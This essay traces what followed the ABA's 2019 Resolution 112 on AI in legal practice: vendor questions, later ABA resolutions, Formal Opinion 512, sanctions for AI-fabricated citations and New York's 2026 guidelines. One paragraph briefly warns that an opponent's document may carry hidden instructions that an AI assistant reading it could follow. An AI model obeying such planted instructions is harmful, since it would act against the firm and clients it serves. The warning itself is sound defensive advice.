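- Confidentiality: In which data center, backup site and country will client information sit? Does the vendor encrypt it and keep each client's data separate?
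- Records: Does the tool keep a secure audit trail that would let someone identify a faulty decision, and can the firm set how long it lasts?

The Section did not expect the answers to eliminate bias. According to Patrick Law Group, bias is probably unavoidable, but a lawyer who has identified it can allow for it and add other controls.

### Buying a research assistant

Suppose a firm of 40 lawyers wants a generative research assistant. The product searches a database of cases, and a language model writes a memo from the results. The vendor built the search but rents the model from a large AI developer.

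The vendor can answer the questions about function, confidentiality and records, and the firm should put those answers in the contract. A useful audit trail would save each request, the cases retrieved, the memo and the version of the model. It would also contain client confidences, so keeping it for years increases the risk of exposing them. The State Bar of Arizona's *GenAI Tool Evaluation Checklist for Legal Practice* goes further than the 2019 questions by asking what metadata or derived data the vendor creates from a lawyer's use of the tool.

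The vendor can describe the case database and how often it adds new decisions. It probably can't say what data the rented model was trained on, because the large developers don't publish full lists. This gap is tolerable for research, because lawyers can check the retrieved cases, but it is more troubling for bias.

The firm has to test for bias itself. An aggregate display by race would be useless for a tool that writes memos and has no record of any client's race. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites research in which language models recommended harsher sentences for speakers of African American English. The firm could submit the same facts twice, once with the client's statement in that dialect and once in standard English, and compare the advice on a plea offer. It would need to repeat this over many cases because a model's answers to the same request vary.

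The firm should also test accuracy itself, even if the vendor supplies a figure. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, and that official documentation didn't make clear where lawyers should be cautious. Those rates are for 2024 products and may be well out of date, which is another reason for the firm to run its own test.

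The firm could test the tool on 150 questions from closed matters, where its lawyers already know the answers. Checking the memos at 20 minutes each would take 50 hours. If 12 memos contain a serious error, the observed rate is 8 percent and the true rate is probably between about 5 and 13 percent. A vendor's claim of a 2 percent error rate would then be hard to believe, at least for this firm's kind of work. The lawyers should count omissions as errors, because a memo can have only correct citations and still leave out the case that decides the matter.

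A test like this can still miss errors that appear only in long sessions. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that a model can start fabricating authorities after a period of flawless output. A lawyer who checked only the first five citations would then miss the fabricated ones, so some of the 150 questions should come at the end of long conversations.

The 2019 list omits other current risks. The vendor may replace the rented model a month after the purchase, and the firm's test results would then be for a product it no longer uses. The contract should require notice of such a change, and the firm should then rerun the test. An opponent's document may contain hidden instructions to an AI system, and an assistant that reads the document may follow them. This matters more if the assistant can also send email or file papers, so the firm should ask what the tool can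 do without a lawyer's approval and turn off any functions the firm doesn't need.

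## What followed, and how much of it can be traced to the resolution

In a passage of its report quoted by LawSites, the Section said it would study "a possible model standard" for courts' and lawyers' use of AI with other interested ABA groups. It also suggested that the ABA and its members could use the resolution to promote continuing legal education, the courses lawyers take after they qualify.

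In 2020, Nelson and Simek described the first plan more firmly, praising the Section for "forming a working group" that would write guidelines and might bring a model standard to the House. But elsewhere in the same article they describe the group as still "to be established," so it may have been only a plan. No record of its members, meetings or conclusions has come to light, and neither has a model standard.

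It is very unlikely that delegates adopted a follow-up to Resolution 112 in the next three years. Sponsors of a resolution fill in a form, on which they list relevant ABA policies and state whether anyone has submitted a similar resolution before. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023), a policy on organizations that build or use AI, includes the completed form. Its sponsors listed two earlier AI policies, Resolution 112 and a 2022 resolution on pretrial risk scores, and stated that no similar resolution had been submitted.

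The education plan is easier to match to later events. The Section holds an annual institute on AI and robotics, and in August 2024 it published a book on AI and law with more than 40 contributors. *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024), the first report of an ABA task force on AI, mentions both. It calls a recent institute the fifth, so the series began at about the time of the resolution. But a section devoted to technology law would probably have run such a program anyway.

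### Who heard about it

Ambrogi complained on LawSites that neither the resolution nor the report offered much on how courts and lawyers should address the issues. That is a fair criticism of the resolution but a little harsh on the report, which at least gave lawyers questions to ask vendors. Ambrogi also thought that part of the purpose was to raise awareness, which depends more on how many lawyers heard the message than on how detailed it was.

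Early in 2019, before the resolution, a course text from PLI, which trains practicing lawyers, noted that there were no ethics opinions on AI. The resolution then got some coverage. Nelson and Simek recorded a podcast about it that August with Ed Walters, the head of the legal research company Fastcase. Goldsmith reprinted the full text for British readers, and Rourk explained it in the Dallas Bar Association's newspaper in January 2020.

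Most of these writers already followed legal technology, and even they were slow to learn of the resolution. eDiscovery Today, a blog about the software lawyers use to search documents, covered it in July 2020, when the blog's author had "just discovered" it. If a specialist could miss the resolution for eleven months, many lawyers in general practice probably never heard of it.

### Two more House resolutions

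The House addressed AI again in February 2022 with Resolution 700, which passed 322 to 30. The Criminal Justice Section introduced it, with the Section of Civil Rights and Social Justice and the National Bar Association as co-sponsors. The ABA Journal did not name the Section of Science & Technology Law as a sponsor.

Resolution 700 is far more specific than Resolution 112. It urges governments not to use pretrial risk-assessment tools unless the data behind them is transparent, public and validated to show the absence of bias. It also calls for continuing independent evaluation, and for changes to any tool found to have an adverse racial or economic impact. The sponsors had evidence that validation was lacking, since a 2019 review by the Pretrial Justice Institute found that two out of three US counties used such tools but only 45 percent of those counties reported having validation studies.

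The arguments for Resolution 700 came from criminal justice, although its concerns overlap with item 1 of Resolution 112, which covers both bias and transparency. Stephen Saltzburg, who introduced Resolution 700, told delegates that risk assessments "are only as good as the data that goes into them," and its report discussed racial disparities in arrests, bail and charging. The dispute over COMPAS had made those arguments familiar well before the House voted on Resolution 112. Even if the sponsors listed Resolution 112 on their form, that would show only that they had answered the question about existing policies.

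The same caution applies to Resolution 604, which the House adopted on February 6, 2023. The accompanying report quotes Resolution 112 in full, under the code 19A112, and states that the new resolution "builds on and is consistent with" it and Resolution 700. This is the clearest trace of Resolution 112 in later ABA policy, but the sentence comes in a short section on existing policy and reappears almost word for word on the form. None of the report's 45 footnotes cites Resolution 112. The report relies on NIST, the OECD's principles for AI and the published principles of companies such as Microsoft and Google for its main ideas.

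The ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force sponsored Resolution 604. Of the five groups behind it, the Section was the last to sign on, on December 20, 2022. The resolution asks for three things:

- AI systems should remain under human authority, oversight and control.
- People and organizations should answer for harm their use of AI causes, unless they took reasonable measures to prevent it.
- Developers should document their key decisions about data, design and risk, so that someone can later trace what went wrong.

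It also urges Congress, federal agencies and the states to follow these guidelines in legislation and standards, which gives ABA lobbyists a position to advocate.

Resolution 604, adopted in 2023, applies to AI in any field. It covers the bank's loan model, which the words "in the practice of law" excluded in 2019, and its report mentions loans among the decisions at stake. The House therefore adopted a policy about as broad as the Section's original draft, though addressed to different people. Resolution 604 does not supply the missing model standard, because a footnote says it "does not purport to alter lawyers' obligations" under the conduct rules. Another footnote suggests algorithmic bias as a possible subject for future ABA resolutions, more than three years after Resolution 112 put bias first on its list.

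Some delegates seem to have given the earlier policy little thought. The Federalist Society's *ABA Creates Artificial Intelligence Task Force* reports that one of them argued during the debate that "The ABA needs policy on it." The delegate was talking about having a say while lawmakers wrote AI laws. Resolution 112 was nearly useless for that purpose, so the remark is weak evidence that the delegate had forgotten it.

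### The Task Force and the people behind it

ABA president Mary Smith created the Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence in August 2023. Its leaders came largely from the Section. ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips* identifies the task force's chair, Lucy Thomson, as a past chair of the Section. She had also helped develop Resolution 604 and introduced it in the House. The vice-chairs included Cynthia Cwik, another past chair of the Section, and Laura Possessky, its chair at the time. The advisory council included Andrew Perlman, who in 2011 had defended the rule changes that the Section later used to argue for supervising AI.

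This continuity is better evidence of a connection than the citation in Resolution 604, but the connection is between people. Lawyers who cared about AI in 2019 still cared about it in 2023, and they would probably have kept working on it if the House had rejected Resolution 112. The ABA Journal's account of how the Task Force came about does not mention Resolution 112. It begins with Thomson's work on cybersecurity and Resolution 604, after which Thomson and Possessky discussed the idea with Smith before Smith took office.

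The Task Force ran webinars, surveyed law schools and published two annual reports. The first report has a chapter on legal ethics that works through the Model Rules and lists guidance from eight jurisdictions but does not mention Resolution 112. The same report's discussion of risk calls the House's adoption of Resolution 604 "a significant step."

In 2025 a working group of judges and legal technologists produced guidelines for judges on the responsible use of AI. Under the guidelines, judges may use AI for help, but they must verify its output independently and remain solely responsible for their decisions. The Section had proposed to study a model standard, and these guidelines are the closest the ABA has come to the half that covers courts. However, they are guidance from a task force and came six years after the resolution.

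The Task Force published its 56-page final report in December 2025. LawNext reported that the ABA Center for Innovation would take over the Task Force's findings and recommendations. A few months later, the ABA's lobbying office reviewed the association's work on AI in an ABA Journal article, *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*. The article covered policies from 2023, 2025 and February 2026, but not Resolution 112 or Resolution 700. The office was writing about Congress, so it had no particular reason to mention a policy for courts and lawyers. Still, a reader relying on the article would think the ABA's policy on AI began in 2023.

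### Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, on July 29, 2024. The opinion applies the Model Rules to AI one duty at a time, as the Section's report did five years earlier, and is the closest thing the report has to a successor in subject matter.

| Duty | The Section's report (2019) | Formal Opinion 512 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Know what AI is available and roughly how it works | Understand the particular tool's abilities and limits, and check its output as far as the task requires |
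| Communication | Discuss the use of AI, and perhaps a decision not to use it | Depends on the facts; tell clients who ask, and consult them if the output will influence a significant decision |
| Fees | Not using AI might make a fee unreasonable | Bill for hours actually worked, and generally not for learning to use the tool |
| Confidentiality | Protect information that goes to vendors | Get informed consent before entering client information in a tool that learns from it |
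| Supervision | Treat AI as a nonlawyer to supervise | Set policies, train the people who use AI, and vet vendors |
| Candor to courts | Absent from Nelson and Simek's summary | Check citations and arguments before filing, and correct errors |
| Bias | A separate subject, tied to Rule 8.4(g) | Mentioned as a cause of unreliable or discriminatory output, with no section of its own |

The opinion does not appear to cite Resolution 112. The overlap in the first five rows is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who applies the Model Rules to software will produce much the same list. The PLI text had identified competence, communication, confidentiality and supervision before the House voted.

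In 2019 the Section worried about lawyers who billed for hours that AI could have saved, and by 2024 the committee also had to deal with lawyers who used AI but might bill as if they hadn't. The opinion's guidance on supervision focuses on the people who use the tools and the companies that supply them, which avoids the Section's doubtful claim that a nonlawyer need not be human.

Candor is the most important addition because a chatbot can write a brief that cites nonexistent cases. A predictive coding tool can miss a relevant document, but it doesn't write anything a lawyer might file.

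### Fabricated citations as a test

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury case in Manhattan, two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had told the court he did not know that ChatGPT's content could be false.

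An awareness campaign should reduce that kind of ignorance. The Section's report did not warn about chatbots that invent cases, since lawyers weren't using them in 2019. But following its general advice on competence would have prevented the filing. Schwartz either hadn't received that advice or hadn't applied it.

Many others have made the same mistake since. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, began a database of court decisions involving material fabricated by AI. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

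The total doesn't show that the resolution failed. The resolution addressed courts and lawyers, so it was unlikely to reach the people without lawyers who account for most of the cases. The database also can't show how often lawyers' use of AI leads to such cases, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with it. The 800 cases come from a profession with about 1.3 million members in the United States alone. Charlotin, whose database includes cases from dozens of countries, doesn't think there are that many, "all things considered."

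The figure also has no comparison group, because the House addressed the resolution to every court and lawyer in the country at once. A better test would compare lawyers who had taken a course based on the report with similar lawyers who hadn't. No one appears to have tried this.

The recent fall in cases is no easier to credit to the ABA. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19 percent. By late November the fourth quarter had produced only 117. At that pace it would end at about 200, though some decisions probably take a while to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools and, according to Robert, calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue." If that is right, technical improvements have reduced fake citations more than the efforts of any bar association.

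But fewer fake citations don't necessarily mean that lawyers have become more careful. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief with these errors still cites real cases, so a clerk who looks them up may notice nothing wrong. The errors are much less likely to end up in Charlotin's database, and catching them takes a lawyer who knows the case.

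The count shows only that hundreds of lawyers cited made-up law in their filings years after the ABA urged lawyers to address the risks of AI. The resolution didn't prevent those filings. It may have prevented others, but no database records the fake citations that lawyers caught before filing.

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit cited the database by name, and other appeals courts have quoted Castel's line to lawyers. No court decision or law review article is known to rely on Resolution 112, though a thorough search of legal databases might find some. Judges would seldom need the resolution, because when a lawyer cites a fake case, they can rely on their court's own rules and on *Mata*.

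### New York in 2026

State and city bars have since gone into far more detail than the ABA House of Delegates did in 2019. On October 31, 2026, the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 96-page document with 20 guidelines.

Several of the guidelines' subjects go back to 2019. Guideline 1B covers "Bias, Reliability, and Consequential Uses," giving bias more prominence than Opinion 512 does. Guideline 9D groups nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems under supervision, much as the Section did. Other subjects reflect newer tools and problems. Guideline 8A covers candor and court submissions, and 9E covers agentic AI, meaning systems with authority to take actions themselves.

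The likeness to the Section's report has a simpler explanation than influence. New York has its own rules on competence and supervision, modeled on the ABA's, and a committee applying them to AI in 2026 would have addressed bias and vendors without the 2019 report. By then it also had Opinion 512, guidance from many other states and three years of sanctions to draw on. A link to Resolution 112 is possible but not established.

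In an August policy paper, a New York City Bar Association committee had concluded that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment" and called for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. This proposal is more ambitious than the Section's because states could make such a framework binding. It also suggests that little came of the 2019 plan, since a bar committee was still asking for a national standard seven years after the Section said it would study one.
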